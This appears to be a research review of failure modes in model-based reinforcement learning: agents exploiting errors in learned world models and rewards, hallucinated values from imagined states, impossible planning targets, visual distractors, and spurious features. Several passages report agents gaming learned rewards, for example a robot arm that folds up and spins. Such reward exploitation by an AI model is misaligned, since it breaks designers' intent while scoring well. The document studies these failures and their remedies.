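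DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997 gives an effective horizon of about 333. The safe action is then worth 333 and the risky one 77, so the same 1% error reduces the return by more than three quarters. To keep the possible loss below 1 at this horizon, the model could misplace at most about one part in 110,000 of the probability. If the designer tolerated losing a tenth of the maximum return, the limit would be about one part in 3,000.

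These are worst-case limits. In the paper's two exploitable examples at γ = 0.9, the formula allows reversals of up to 8.8 and 8.5, but the largest actual reversals are 0.7 and 4.4. The result also assumes that the agent judges policies by their full discounted return in the model. DreamerV3 simulates only 15 steps and uses its critic to estimate the return after that, so the formula does not directly apply to it.

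### Errors in dynamics and errors in learned reward

The theory so far assumes a fixed reward function. But DreamerV3 and MuZero also learn to predict rewards, so a policy can exploit a false reward prediction even when the model simulates the situation correctly. In Doom, a simulation error could make a fireball vanish, while a reward prediction error could let it hit the player with no loss of points.

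Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, separated the two sources. Let ε_rew be the largest error in a predicted reward and ε_dyn the largest error in a predicted next state. For a given policy, the gap between its real return and its return in the model is at most

ε_rew / (1 − γ) + C × ε_dyn, where C = γL_r(1 + L_π) / [(1 − γ)(1 − γL_f(1 + L_π))].

The three L terms measure sensitivity. L_f is the most the next state can change per unit of change in the current state or action. L_r is the same measure for the reward, and L_π is the same measure for the policy's action. A reward error at one step affects only that step's reward, while a dynamics error also shifts every later state. With γ = 0.9, L_r = 1 and the other two at 0.5, a unit of reward error can cause a loss of 10, and a unit of dynamics error can cause a loss of about 42.

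The formula requires deterministic dynamics and γL_f(1 + L_π) < 1. The second condition limits how fast small differences between states can grow. With γ = 0.9, they can grow by at most about 11% per step, so an environment with L_f = 1 fails the condition if L_π is above about 0.11. Timor and colleagues found that the bound held in all 525 cases they simulated, but the actual gap was typically about 65 times smaller than the bound.

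They also measured how quickly the two errors shrink with more data, in an artificial environment whose rules came from random neural networks. Ten times as much data cut the reward error by about 89% but the dynamics error by only about 22%. They think this may be because a reward is a single number, while a next state consists of many. If this pattern holds more widely, dynamics errors will make up more of the problem as agents gather data. It may not hold in a game like Minecraft, where rewards are rare, so the reward predictor sees few examples.

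Consistent reward errors are more dangerous than random ones. Timor and colleagues proved that random errors averaging to zero do not change the expected direction of a standard policy update, so their effect averages out over enough rollouts. A consistent bias can change that direction, and averaging over more rollouts does not remove it. A trained reward predictor's errors tend to be consistent. If it overrates dark caves, for example, it does so every time the agent imagines one, so more imagined practice teaches the policy to seek caves more reliably.

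An experimenter could test whether the learned dynamics or the reward predictor is at fault by scoring the model's imagined states with the true reward function. If a plan still scores well but fails in reality, the dynamics are wrong, and if its score drops sharply, the reward predictor is wrong.

### Short rollouts and frequent replanning

The simplest precaution is to imagine only a few steps ahead, which gives errors less time to grow. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) reports an encouraging result with a planner that, at each step, draws five action sequences from the agent's policy and adjusts them to raise the predicted return. The planner then carries out the first action of the best sequence and plans again.

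This planner directly seeks high predicted returns, which could lead it to exploit the model's errors. Spieler and Behnke checked a version built on Dreamer, a predecessor of DreamerV3, on Acrobot, the pendulum task. Over three training runs with ten test episodes each, the predicted returns stayed close to the actual ones. They concluded that the agent may not have been exploiting its model, and credited its short 15-step horizon and constant replanning. Replanning lets the agent start again from a real observation before it has acted for long on a false prediction.

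This is a counterexample to the idea that optimizing against a learned model always produces inflated forecasts. But it covers a single task, on which this version of the agent averaged only 147 of a possible 1,000 points. Spieler and Behnke also didn't vary the horizon or the replanning in this test, so their explanation remains a guess.

A small gap is also limited evidence that the model is accurate, because it covers only the policy the agent chose. The agent in the MuZero section that always walked right would have had a gap of zero, even though its model was wrong about the door.

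### Ensembles and pessimism

An agent can also try to detect where its predictions are unreliable by using an ensemble, a set of networks that learn the same task from different random starting points. Their predictions tend to be similar where data are plentiful and to differ where data are scarce. Suppose three networks put the chance of a full box at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.24. If the agent subtracts one standard deviation from the average, it values the box at 0.36 and takes the sure 0.4. If all three networks predict 0.6, the agent subtracts nothing and opens the box as before.

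Spieler and Behnke found that disagreement among an ensemble of five value networks was a useful warning of low returns on a task in which a simulated dog has to run. They used the ensemble with a planning agent called BMPC. When BMPC followed its policy without planning, the rank correlation between disagreement and return was −0.93, so episodes with more disagreement usually had lower returns. The correlation between disagreement and the error in the value estimates was weaker, at 0.68. With Dream-MPC's planner, the correlations were −0.80 and 0.46.

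Pessimistic methods discourage an agent from relying on predictions that may be wrong. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes several designed for agents that learn only from recordings. MOPO lowers the predicted return where an ensemble disagrees, and MOReL ends an imagined rollout once uncertainty passes a threshold. COMBO reduces the estimated value of unfamiliar actions without measuring uncertainty. MuZero's policy prior similarly restrains its search by favouring familiar moves, but it doesn't measure uncertainty either.

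Pessimism can lower an agent's performance. Spieler and Behnke took two trained agents, BMPC and TD-MPC2, and added a small penalty for disagreement between value networks, without retraining the agents. The table shows average scores on three sets of simulated robot tasks. The Meta-World scores are success rates.

| Tasks | TD-MPC2 | TD-MPC2 with penalty | BMPC | BMPC with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
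| DeepMind Control | 657 | 652 | 711 | 712 |
| Meta-World | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| HumanoidBench | 761 | 166 | 769 | 608 |

Most of the drop in scores on HumanoidBench came from one task, reaching for a point with the left hand, where TD-MPC2's score fell from 5,037 to 399. The penalty raised BMPC's scores on several other tasks. Each task had only three training runs, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

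A penalty for unfamiliarity protects an agent from a box that the model overrates, but it also gives the agent another reason to avoid a door that the model underrates. Like MuZero's policy prior, the penalty is a serious limitation for an agent meant to come up with new plans.

### Repairing the model with human judgments

RENEW is meant to correct the model instead of keeping the agent away from the model's errors. People can often see that an imagined event is impossible even if they couldn't perform the task, so a person compares two imagined events and picks the more realistic one.

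The wording of the question can affect whether training rewards an exploit. Suppose one imagined route through a maze takes seven steps and another takes three by passing through a wall. A person asked to judge realism will reject the shorter route, but a person asked to judge success may prefer it, and training on that answer would reward the exploit.

If the model gives probability p to one event and q to the other, the loss uses p/(p + q) as the predicted chance that the person prefers the first. For example, a model that gives 0.6 to passing through the wall and 0.4 to being blocked predicts a 40% chance that the person will choose "blocked". If the person chooses it, training raises that event's probability relative to the other. RENEW uses an ensemble of models and concentrates its questions on situations where they disagree.

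Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested it on mazes with 1,600 answers and compared it with a version that picked its questions uniformly at random. The table shows the percentage of transitions each model predicted correctly.

| Maze size | Before repair | Random questions | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

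In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, RENEW improved an already trained model, while random questions made it worse. But on two simple control tasks with continuous motion, random questions worked better than RENEW when both methods had enough training updates.

The answers in all these tests came from a program that knew the true rules, so the results don't show how well the method works with people. Answers are also an inefficient way to learn dynamics from scratch. In the first set of experiments, a model needed about a million answers to learn as much as it could from 1,000 recorded transitions.

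Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured prediction errors but not whether policies trained in the repaired models did better in the real mazes. Higher accuracy should help, but one remaining gap in a wall may be enough for a policy to find a false shortcut. People can also judge only the predictions that the agent can display, so the method would need a decoder to work with a model like MuZero's.

Some errors would be hard for a person to see because the predicted outcome is realistic and only its frequency is wrong. A fireball that vanishes in mid-air is easy to notice, but a monster that doesn't shoot looks normal, even if the model makes this happen far too often. A full box and an empty box are both realistic, so a person has no reason to suspect that the model has set the probability at 0.6 instead of 0.2.

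## Values assigned to imagined states that cannot occur

A learned model can predict a situation that could never occur, such as a player standing inside a wall. The agent never reaches that situation, so no real reward can correct the critic's estimate of its value. Planning can still copy that estimate into the values of real situations.

### How a false value spreads

Suppose an agent moves between two cells, A and B. Moving right from B earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Moving left from A leaves the agent where it is, because there is a wall. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, moving right is worth 1 from B and 0.9 from A. Moving left from A wastes a step and is worth 0.81.

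Now suppose the model predicts that moving left from A leads to a third cell, X, inside the wall. The critic has no data about X, and its estimate for X happens to be 2. If each update corrects half of the error, the estimate for moving left from A changes like this:

Imagined move: the target is 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the estimate rises from 0.81 to 1.31
Real move: the target is 0 + 0.9 × 1.31 = 1.17, so the estimate falls to 1.24
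Imagined move: the target is 1.8 again, so the estimate rises to 1.52

The real move corrects very little because the agent returns to A, whose value the critic now overestimates. If real and imagined moves keep alternating, the estimate settles between 1.63 and 1.71, about twice the correct value. The agent then prefers walking into the wall to walking towards the reward. The error can also spread to B, where the estimated value of moving left soon reaches about 1.5, more than the reward of 1 on the right.

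All the rewards in this example are correct, including the predicted ones. The harm comes from a false prediction about where a move leads, combined with an arbitrary value estimate for the predicted state.

### The hallucinated value hypothesis

In *Hallucinating Value* (2020), Jafferjee, Imani and colleagues proposed that planning hinders learning when it moves the values of real states towards those of simulated ones. They tested this on Dyna, a 1990 design in which the agent learns from each real step and then makes extra updates from steps that its model simulates. They compared it with Q-learning, which learns from real steps alone.

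Their versions of Dyna differed in two ways. The model could run forwards, predicting what follows a state, or backwards, predicting what came before it. An update could use the value estimate one step later, or add up the rewards over several steps before using an estimate.

When the model runs forwards, the value of an imagined state helps set the value of the real state before it. When the model takes one step backwards, the real state comes last, so its value updates the imagined state. If the imagined state is impossible, this only changes the value of a state the agent will never visit. But a second step backwards may lead from the impossible state to a real one, and a one-step update will then copy the false value into the real state. A multi-step update avoids this because it always uses the value of the real state at the end of the sequence.

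Jafferjee and colleagues first tried these versions in Borderworld, a grid with a reward in the middle and a border the agent cannot enter. They gave each agent a model that was perfect except that it predicted moves into the border. They also started the values high, so the border cells looked attractive.

| Model | Update | Moves real values towards imagined ones? | Result in Borderworld |
|---|---|---|---|
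| Forward | One-step | Yes | Failed |
| Forward | Multi-step | Yes | Failed |
| Backward, repeated | One-step | Yes | Failed |
| Backward, one step only | One-step | No | Better than Q-learning |
| Backward, repeated | Multi-step | No | Best |

After 100,000 steps, the three failing agents gave high values to real cells near the border and moved towards the border instead of the reward. In two of them, planning had begun to lower the values of the border cells themselves, but too slowly to help.

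Borderworld shows that false values can badly harm an agent's performance, but the researchers had built in both the false predictions and the high starting values. So they also tested agents with learned models on Cart Pole, Puddle World (crossing a grid while avoiding puddles) and Catcher (catching falling objects). The same three versions did worse than Q-learning, and the other two did better. In Cart Pole, those two reached the best policy in about 5,000 real steps, while Q-learning had not reached it after 20,000.

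*Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, a later version of the paper, reports more mixed results. With models trained in advance, two of the three suspect versions beat Q-learning on Cart Pole, and the one-step backward version did worse than Q-learning in Puddle World. The multi-step backward version was still generally the best. Letting the models keep learning did not remove the problem, possibly because a hallucinated value can also be too low, in which case the agent seldom tests it.

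The benchmark experiments compared scores and did not count how often the models predicted impossible states, so they support the hypothesis only indirectly. The multi-step backward method can also still give real states the wrong values. If its model predicts a path through a wall, the method values a real cell on the far side as if that shortcut existed, even though the value at the end of the path is correct.

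DreamerV3 could have the same problem, because its model runs forwards and its training targets include the critic's estimates of imagined states. With its usual settings, if the critic overestimates the value of the last state in a 15-step rollout by 1, the target for the first state rises by about 0.47.

### Targets that do not exist and targets out of reach

Some planners use imagined states as destinations. Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024) studied two such planners in *Identifying and Addressing Delusions for Target-Directed Decision Making*. Skipper imagines a set of waypoints, estimates the distances and rewards between them, and plans a route to the goal. LEAP searches for a single chain of waypoints, so one impossible waypoint spoils the whole plan.

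Zhao and colleagues tested both agents in a grid game with deadly lava. The agent has to collect a sword and a shield, in either order, before it reaches a monster guarding treasure. It cannot put either item down again. The agents' imagined targets went wrong in two ways:

- A nonexistent target is one that the agent could never reach from anywhere, such as a cell surrounded by lava or a picture of the game with no player in it.
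- An unreachable target is a real state that the agent cannot get to from its present one. Once it has the sword, for example, it can never return to a state in which it lacks the sword.

An unreachable target looks normal when seen on its own. It may have been a good target a few moves earlier, so the agent has to judge each target relative to its own current state.

In *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis that extends this work, Zhao (2025) reports that about 3% of Skipper's imagined targets were nonexistent and about 5% were unreachable. Skipper chose among 24 candidates at a time in this game, so if the errors were independent, 86% of these sets would contain at least one impossible target. The planner is likely to pick such a target if it seems to offer a shortcut.

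Skipper and LEAP already estimated distances, but their usual training gave them little practice with impossible targets. Hindsight relabelling, a common training method, takes a state that the agent reached later in an episode and treats it as if it had been the target. This produces many successful examples from little experience, but an agent trained only on targets it reached never learns to recognise impossible ones.

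### Learning to reject impossible targets

Zhao's remedy is an evaluator, a separate network that estimates how many steps the agent will need to reach a target. For a target g, a state s and the state s′ that follows it, the learning rule is

D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g).

D(s′, g) is 0 if s′ matches the target and infinite if the episode ends at s′ without reaching it. For a target two steps away, the estimates along the path settle at 2 and 1. If the agent never reaches the target, no state has a value of 0, so the estimates keep rising until they hit the maximum, which was 16 in the experiments. The evaluator can therefore learn which targets are impossible without anyone labelling them.

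The network outputs a probability for each number of steps, so it can estimate whether the agent could reach a state on its next move or only after more steps.

The rule works only if the training data include impossible targets. Zhao's main version drew its targets from three sources.

| Source of the target | Share of training examples | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The same episode | 50% | Learning short distances accurately |
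| Any episode of the same task | 25% | Recognizing unreachable states and judging long distances |
| The agent's own imagination | 25% | Recognizing nonexistent states |

For example, the agent may pick up the sword first in one episode and the shield first in another. Pairing a sword-only state from the first episode with a shield-only state from the second teaches the evaluator that the agent cannot get from one to the other.

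### Results on new tasks

The agents trained on 50 layouts of the game for 1.5 million steps. The researchers then tested them on 80 new layouts, some with less lava than in training and some with more, and repeated the experiment with 20 random seeds. With the evaluator, Skipper headed for impossible targets less often and did significantly better on the new layouts. LEAP also improved, although the researchers had to use a smaller grid because its plans failed so often on the full-sized one.

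The best mix of training targets depended on the game. In the sword-and-shield game, Skipper gained most when the extra targets came from other episodes, which expose the agent to unreachable states. In a simpler game without the sword and shield, where no target is temporarily unreachable, it gained most from imagined targets. We would expect this if the improvement came from rejecting impossible targets, but that was probably not the only cause. The extra examples also taught the agents about targets they could reach, and Zhao thinks this explains LEAP's best result in the sword-and-shield game.

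Zhao and colleagues found that Skipper did worst when its distance estimates were trained only on pairs drawn across all episodes, because it became bad at judging short distances.

Zhao and colleagues also added the evaluator to Dyna. The agent cancelled an update when the evaluator estimated less than a 5% chance of reaching the imagined state in one step. In the two-cell example, this should block the false update from X, since the agent has never moved from A into the wall. Dyna's values became more accurate and its scores improved significantly. This is more direct evidence for the hallucinated value hypothesis than a comparison of forward and backward models, because the agents with and without the evaluator differed only in whether they rejected suspicious updates. But the result covers only the layouts used in training. They also adapted the method to DreamerV2, the predecessor of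 DreamerV3, but lacked the computing power to produce results.

An evaluator can also wrongly reject a target that is possible. It estimates distances under the agent's current policy, so a state that the agent could reach only with a new skill may appear as unreachable as the inside of a wall. The evaluator could therefore block new plans, as a penalty for uncertainty could.

### A wrong value or a wrong belief?

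*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* separates capability failures from goal failures. In the thesis, Zhao relates capability to how well an agent carries out its targets, and goals to whether those targets are valid. On this account, an agent shows less goal misgeneralization if it imagines fewer impossible targets or rejects more of them. A better evaluator also reduces capability failures, because judging a target requires knowing what the agent can do.

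Skipper heads for an impossible waypoint because the waypoint seems to lie on a short route to the treasure. It still values the treasure and is wrong about how to get there, whereas this account treats the waypoint itself as a goal. An evaluator also would not help an agent that has learned to run past a coin to the end of the level. The agent can actually reach the end of the level, so the evaluator would accept it as a target.

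Zhao's results suggest that many of Skipper's bad choices came from false beliefs. After the evaluator corrected the agent's estimates of what it could reach, without changing its reward function, the agent chose fewer impossible targets.

False beliefs and wrong values are harder to tell apart in an agent that learns its values from imagined experience. In the two-cell example, X has no correct value because no return ever follows from a state that cannot occur. At first, the agent only has a false belief about where a move leads. Once planning has copied the estimate for X into the value of moving left from A, the agent also has a wrong value for a real action.

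Replacing the learned model with a correct one would normally expose a false belief, but it can then mislead. The correct model predicts that moving left from A leads back to A, but the critic still rates A at up to 1.71. Moving left therefore seems to be worth 1.54, compared with 0.9 for moving right, so the agent keeps walking into the wall as if it valued the wall for its own sake.

An experimenter would have to let the critic keep learning with the correct model to find out where the preference came from. Each update would lower the estimate for moving left by 5%. If the other estimates stayed the same, it would take 13 updates for the agent to prefer moving right. A preference for a proxy learned from real rewards, such as the end of the level in CoinRun, would not fade with more practice on the same levels.

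Another test is to make the impossible state possible, for example by removing the wall or starting the agent in that state. The agent should then carry on towards the treasure if it sought the state as a waypoint, but try to stay there if it valued the state for itself.

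## Visual distractors and spurious features in latent world models

A critic that reads latent states can base its value estimates only on what those states contain, and much of what a camera records is irrelevant to the task. Suppose a robot arm receives a reward of 1 for putting a red cube in a tray. A television plays behind the table, and in every training session a blue mug happens to stand next to the tray. Neither affects the reward, but they cause different problems.

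The television is a distractor because its picture keeps changing but doesn't predict reward. A world model that has to reproduce the picture may have too little capacity left to represent the cube, which would probably make the robot clumsy.

The mug is a spurious feature. In training, "the cube is next to the mug" predicts reward about as well as "the cube is in the tray", so the reward predictor or the critic may learn to rely on the mug. If someone then moves the mug across the table, the robot may skilfully put the cube down next to it instead of in the tray, which would be goal misgeneralization.

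### Why a moving background crowds out a small object

In a test environment that Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026) built for *STARWM*, the smallest object is a triangle that covers 53 of the 4,096 pixels in a 64 × 64 image, or 1.3%. Suppose each pixel that the model fails to reproduce adds one unit to the loss. Leaving out the triangle then adds 53 units to the loss, while leaving out the background adds 4,043. Reducing the background error by 1.4% therefore lowers the loss more than drawing the triangle perfectly.

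A still background should do less harm than a video, because the decoder can learn it once and reproduce it in every frame. A video background keeps changing, so the latent state has to encode each new image.

*MInCo* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes another problem. One part of Dreamer's loss trains the latent state to hold as much of the current image as possible. Another part, which keeps observed and imagined latent states close together, discourages the latent state from holding anything the model could not have predicted from the previous state and action. When only the robot moves, the two parts mostly agree, because the robot's action explains most of what changes. They conflict when a television plays in the background, because the first part rewards encoding the television's unpredictable images and the second penalizes it.

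### What DreamerV3's latent state keeps

Zhang and colleagues measured how much distraction impairs DreamerV3. Each image in their environment shows a circle, triangle, square or pentagon. Two of the four actions change its colour, and the other two change its size and, at the largest or smallest size, its shape. The reward is random noise, so it gives the world model no information about what matters.

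The researchers trained small classifiers to read the object's properties from the latent state. They tested the classifiers just after the model had encoded a real image, and again after 15 imagined steps without new images. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would give 25% for shape and 33% for size.

| Scene | Shape at encoding | Shape after 15 imagined steps | Size after 15 imagined steps |
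|---|---|---|---|
| Plain background, fixed position | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Plain background, random position | 99.9 | 67.6 | 92.5 |
| Random video frames, random position | 69.4 | 29.0 | 87.5 |
| Video played in order, random position | 78.0 | 27.0 | 81.3 |

DreamerV3 can represent shape perfectly when nothing else varies. Moving the object to a random position at each step damaged its predictions, even on a plain background. DreamerV3 encoded each position precisely, although it did not help predict the next position. In a version with 20 possible backgrounds, a classifier identified the current background from the latent state 82% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing.

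Colour survived much better than shape, with at least 93% accuracy after 15 imagined steps in both video versions. This is probably because colour affects every pixel of the object, while a circle and a pentagon of the same size differ only near their edges. The pixel-count explanation also fits a test with two objects, in which DreamerV3 did much worse on the smaller one. The classifier identified that object's shape only 40% of the time at encoding and no better than chance after imagination.

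DreamerV3 trains its critic on 15-step rollouts like these. If the reward depended on the object's shape, the critic would have to value imagined states from which the shape had almost disappeared. Training on such a reward would push the model to keep the shape, so the experiment probably overstates the problem for features that often affect reward. It is a fairer test of a world model that learns by prediction before learning which features matter, as in Byrnes's proposal. In such a system, a small feature might never become a concept that can acquire value.

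### Separate streams for relevant and irrelevant content

One remedy is to process the background separately from the latent state. StarWM, by Zhang and colleagues, extends DreamerV3 with an attention module that selects which parts of the image enter the latent state. A second stream carries the rest and helps reconstruct the image, but the agent discards this stream when it imagines future trajectories.

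Two tasks train the attention module. Inferring the robot's action from two successive images favours things the robot moves, and distinguishing successive images from unrelated ones favours things that stay consistent over time. Reconstruction errors cannot change what the module selects. With random video frames in the background, the classifiers identify the shape from StarWM's latent state with 99.9% accuracy at encoding and 99.6% after 15 imagined steps.

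Denoised MDPs, a method from 2022, sorts information by whether the agent can control it and whether it is relevant to reward. It treats information as useful only if it meets both conditions. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024) reports that the method separates relevant from irrelevant content, but that its performance under distraction is moderate and varies widely.

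Zhang and colleagues compared these agents on simulated control tasks with natural videos in the background. The table shows average scores out of 1,000 on two of the six tasks: making a two-legged figure walk and catching a ball in the cup it's attached to. R2-Dreamer is a version of Dreamer that doesn't reconstruct images.

| Agent | Walking, video in order | Walking, random frames | Ball in cup, video in order | Ball in cup, random frames |
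|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 327 | 517 | 118 | 23 |
| Denoised MDPs | 93 | 184 | 168 | 138 |
| R2-Dreamer | 936 | 158 | 359 | 239 |
| StarWM | 905 | 851 | 114 | 98 |
| StarWM with reward prediction | 857 | 873 | 304 | 303 |

Without a distracting video, DreamerV3 scored 954 and 965 on these tasks. With one, StarWM kept most of the walking score but failed to catch the ball. The robot moves the cup directly and the ball only indirectly, so the attention module tended to leave the ball out. Also training the module to predict reward roughly tripled the ball-catching score, but it remained far below DreamerV3's score without a video. Each result is an average of only three training runs.

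Zhang and colleagues conclude that observations alone cannot show whether something predictable but outside the agent's control matters to the task. Reward can provide that information, and several other remedies rely more heavily on reward.

### Merging states with the same future rewards

Bisimulation gives "relevant" a precise meaning. Two states are bisimilar if every action yields the same rewards in both and leads to the same groups of bisimilar states with the same probabilities. Two scenes that differ only in what is on television are bisimilar, so an ideal model would represent both with the same latent state.

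A bisimulation metric turns this definition into a distance. In a common form, the distance between states s and u is

d(s, u) = maxₐ { |R(s, a) − R(u, a)| + γ W(P(s, a), P(u, a)) }.

R is the expected reward for an action, and P is the probability distribution over next states. W, the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, where d itself measures distance. If each action has only one possible outcome, W is the distance d between the two next states.

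Suppose the robot's only action is to carry the cube one step towards the tray. The cube is one step away in state A and two steps away in state B, and after delivery the robot stays in state E without further reward. With γ = 0.9:

d(A, E) = 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1
d(A, B) = 1 + 0.9 × d(E, A) = 1.9

Two states that differ only in the television channel have a bisimulation distance of 0, because their present and later rewards are the same. States A and B have values of 1 and 0.9, which differ by only 0.1, but the bisimulation distance between them is large because their rewards arrive at different times.

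*Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduced VIBES, an agent that aims to group bisimilar states directly, without learning a distance. Like Dreamer, it trains its actor and critic in imagination, but it has no decoder. Its latent state must predict the reward, and must predict the next latent state as accurately as a second network that receives the whole history of images. If the latent state has lost information needed for this prediction, the second network predicts better, and training reduces that gap.

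A latent state that stored everything would satisfy both requirements, so neither forces the model to discard information about the television. The pressure to discard it comes from the latent state's limited capacity, which the theory behind VIBES does not cover.

Freed and colleagues tested VIBES on the Distracting Control Suite, which adds background videos, changing body colours and camera movement to simulated control tasks. After 500,000 steps, VIBES averaged 701 points on six tasks with videos it had not seen in training, while DreamerV3 averaged 277. A version of VIBES that reconstructed images scored 417, so the new loss accounts for about two thirds of the gap between VIBES and DreamerV3, and other differences between the agents account for the rest.

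VIBES scored 930 and DreamerV3 scored 332 on a task in which an arm must reach a target, one of the larger gaps. The arm can't move the target, but the target's position changes between episodes and determines the reward, so VIBES has to represent it.

Results on another benchmark suggest that storing distractors does not always hurt. The benchmark shows a robot arm in front of a real room, which stays the same throughout an episode. Freed and colleagues matched latent states with the five most similar ones from other episodes. When the arm had to lift a cube, 41% of DreamerV3's matches came from episodes with the same room, compared with 8% for VIBES and about 1% expected by chance.

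DreamerV3 still performed as well as VIBES. It scored 607 at lifting the cube and 851 at turning a tap, against 562 and 757 for VIBES, and neither difference was statistically significant. But this DreamerV3 had about three times as many parameters as VIBES, and a much smaller DreamerV3 scored 435 and 105. A large enough model can apparently store the room and still represent the cube, at least when the room doesn't change during the episode.

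### Limiting what the reward predictor can read

A third approach keeps the background in the latent state but tries to prevent the reward predictor from using it. *CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) starts with a trained world model of the same type as Dreamer 4 and recodes its representation of each frame into four groups, according to whether the content responds to the agent's actions and whether it is relevant to reward. A reward predictor reads only the two reward-relevant groups, which encourages the model to learn to encode the information needed to predict reward in those groups.

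One of these groups contains information about things that matter even though the agent doesn't control them, such as the tray in the robot scene. Denoised MDPs discards this information.

To test the separation, Jha and colleagues replayed the same events in front of two backgrounds. In the two tasks they tested, 79% and 74% of the resulting change fell into the reward-irrelevant groups, compared with 44% and 46% in the matching parts of the original representation. Some of the background therefore still affected the groups that the reward predictor uses.

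Jha and colleagues also used the model for planning and scored the results on a scale where random play is 0 and an expert is 1. The average score rose from 0.175 to 0.199 on ten familiar tasks and from 0.246 to 0.307 on six altered versions. Scores rose in both versions with a new background, in one of them from 0.087 to 0.316, but fell in all three with a new maze layout. The researchers report no significance tests.

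The restricted reward predictor cannot have produced these gains directly, because the planner used a different reward predictor that reads all four groups. The recoded representation may help with planning, but the results don't test whether limiting the reward predictor makes its predictions more reliable.

### Removing unfamiliar objects at test time

Training cannot cover every object a world model will encounter. *Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested a real robot arm that had to move a green pepper to a pan, then added objects that its world model had never seen, including a box, a kettle and a pressure cooker. The model sometimes predicted that a failing plan would succeed or that an obstacle would disappear.

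Their method relies on unfamiliar objects tending to warp or dissolve within the first few imagined frames. A vision-language model identifies these objects, an image-editing model removes them from the real image, and the world model predicts again from the edited version. The method then pastes the objects back into the predicted frames so a checker can reject plans that would hit them.

In ten trials per method, this raised successes from two to seven and cut collisions from four to one. The method only handles objects that stay still, and ten trials are too few to measure its benefit precisely.

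Putting the objects back matters for the designer's intention as well as for accuracy. A pressure cooker may not affect whether the pepper reaches the pan, but the designer still doesn't want the robot to knock it over. If a world model learned to discard everything that didn't affect its training reward, its critic might be unable to take the pressure cooker into account.

### When a spurious feature counts as relevant

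Methods that judge a feature's relevance by whether it helps predict reward should help with the television but not with the mug. If the mug always stands next to the tray, a latent state that records the cube's distance from the mug can predict reward about as well as one that records its distance from the tray.

The exact bisimulation metric assigns a distance of 0 to two scenes that differ only in the mug's position, because moving the mug changes no reward in the real environment. But an agent has to learn about rewards from its data, which contain no scenes with the mug elsewhere. Freed and colleagues prove that the best solutions to their training objective group bisimilar states. The proof assumes that the training data cover all histories and actions, but spurious features are a problem because the data lack this coverage.

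Filtering by reward could even make the problem worse. If the mug and the tray both predict reward, storing both in a latent state with limited capacity is redundant. If the latent state keeps only the mug, the critic cannot learn to value the tray until the world model learns to represent it. A model that reconstructs images is more likely to contain both objects. Freed and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation of VIBES, that information it discards for one reward function may be essential for another.

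However, reconstruction has its own bias toward large objects. If the mug is large and the tray is small, the latent state may represent the mug more reliably. The reward predictor would then learn from the mug because it was the better signal. This would be an example of the credit-assignment failure Byrnes describes.

A filter that keeps what the robot controls, instead of what matters for reward, would probably remove the mug because the robot doesn't move it, but it could remove the tray for the same reason. StarWM had this problem on a task where an arm had to reach a fixed target in front of a video played in order. It scored 391 without reward prediction and 789 with it.

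The agent needs experience of the mug and the tray apart. Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020), in *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, rewarded an agent in a grid world for actions that exposed errors in its model of what affects what (its causal model). In the robot scene, this would mean rewarding the robot for pushing the mug away to see what happens. In the grid world, the resulting data produced better causal models than data from random behaviour or from an agent that sought the environment's ordinary reward.

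### Learned rewards when the link breaks

The clearest evidence that learned rewards rely on spurious features comes from preference learning, in which a network learns a reward function from judgments about which of two recorded behaviours is better. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used a known reward function to generate more than 50,000 judgments. They trained a reward network on these judgments, then trained a policy to maximize the network's output. For comparison, they trained another policy on the known reward function.

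| Task for a simulated robot arm | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards almost perfectly ranked new pairs of behaviours that resembled the training data, but they failed when a policy optimized them. In the reaching task, the arm learned to fold up and spin. The learned reward gave this behaviour an average score of 45.0, compared with 3.4 for the policy trained on the true reward, so the failure came from the reward network rather than from poor optimization.

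In most recordings of the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. Suppose the true reward is minus the distance in centimeters between the spoon and the mouth. It is −10 when the spoon is 10 cm in front of the mouth, 0 at the mouth, and −10 again 10 cm behind it. The network instead learned something closer to a signed distance, which would give −10, 0 and +10. The two rules agree on every recording in which the spoon approaches from the front, but the second rewards the robot for moving the spoon behind the person's head.

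In Tien and colleagues' experiments, the policy broke the link between the spurious feature and the true reward by seeking out situations in which the learned reward was high, even though the environment had not changed. They also removed inputs that had no effect on the true reward, such as the arm's joint angles and speeds in the reaching task. Removing them greatly improved the policy, and performance fell almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant inputs left in.

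In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) deliberately built spurious links into a set of small grid games. In three of them, the link held in about 90% of training cases and disappeared in testing. In one, the agent had to pick up a key, and most keys in training were yellow. In testing, keys and other objects were equally likely to be any colour.

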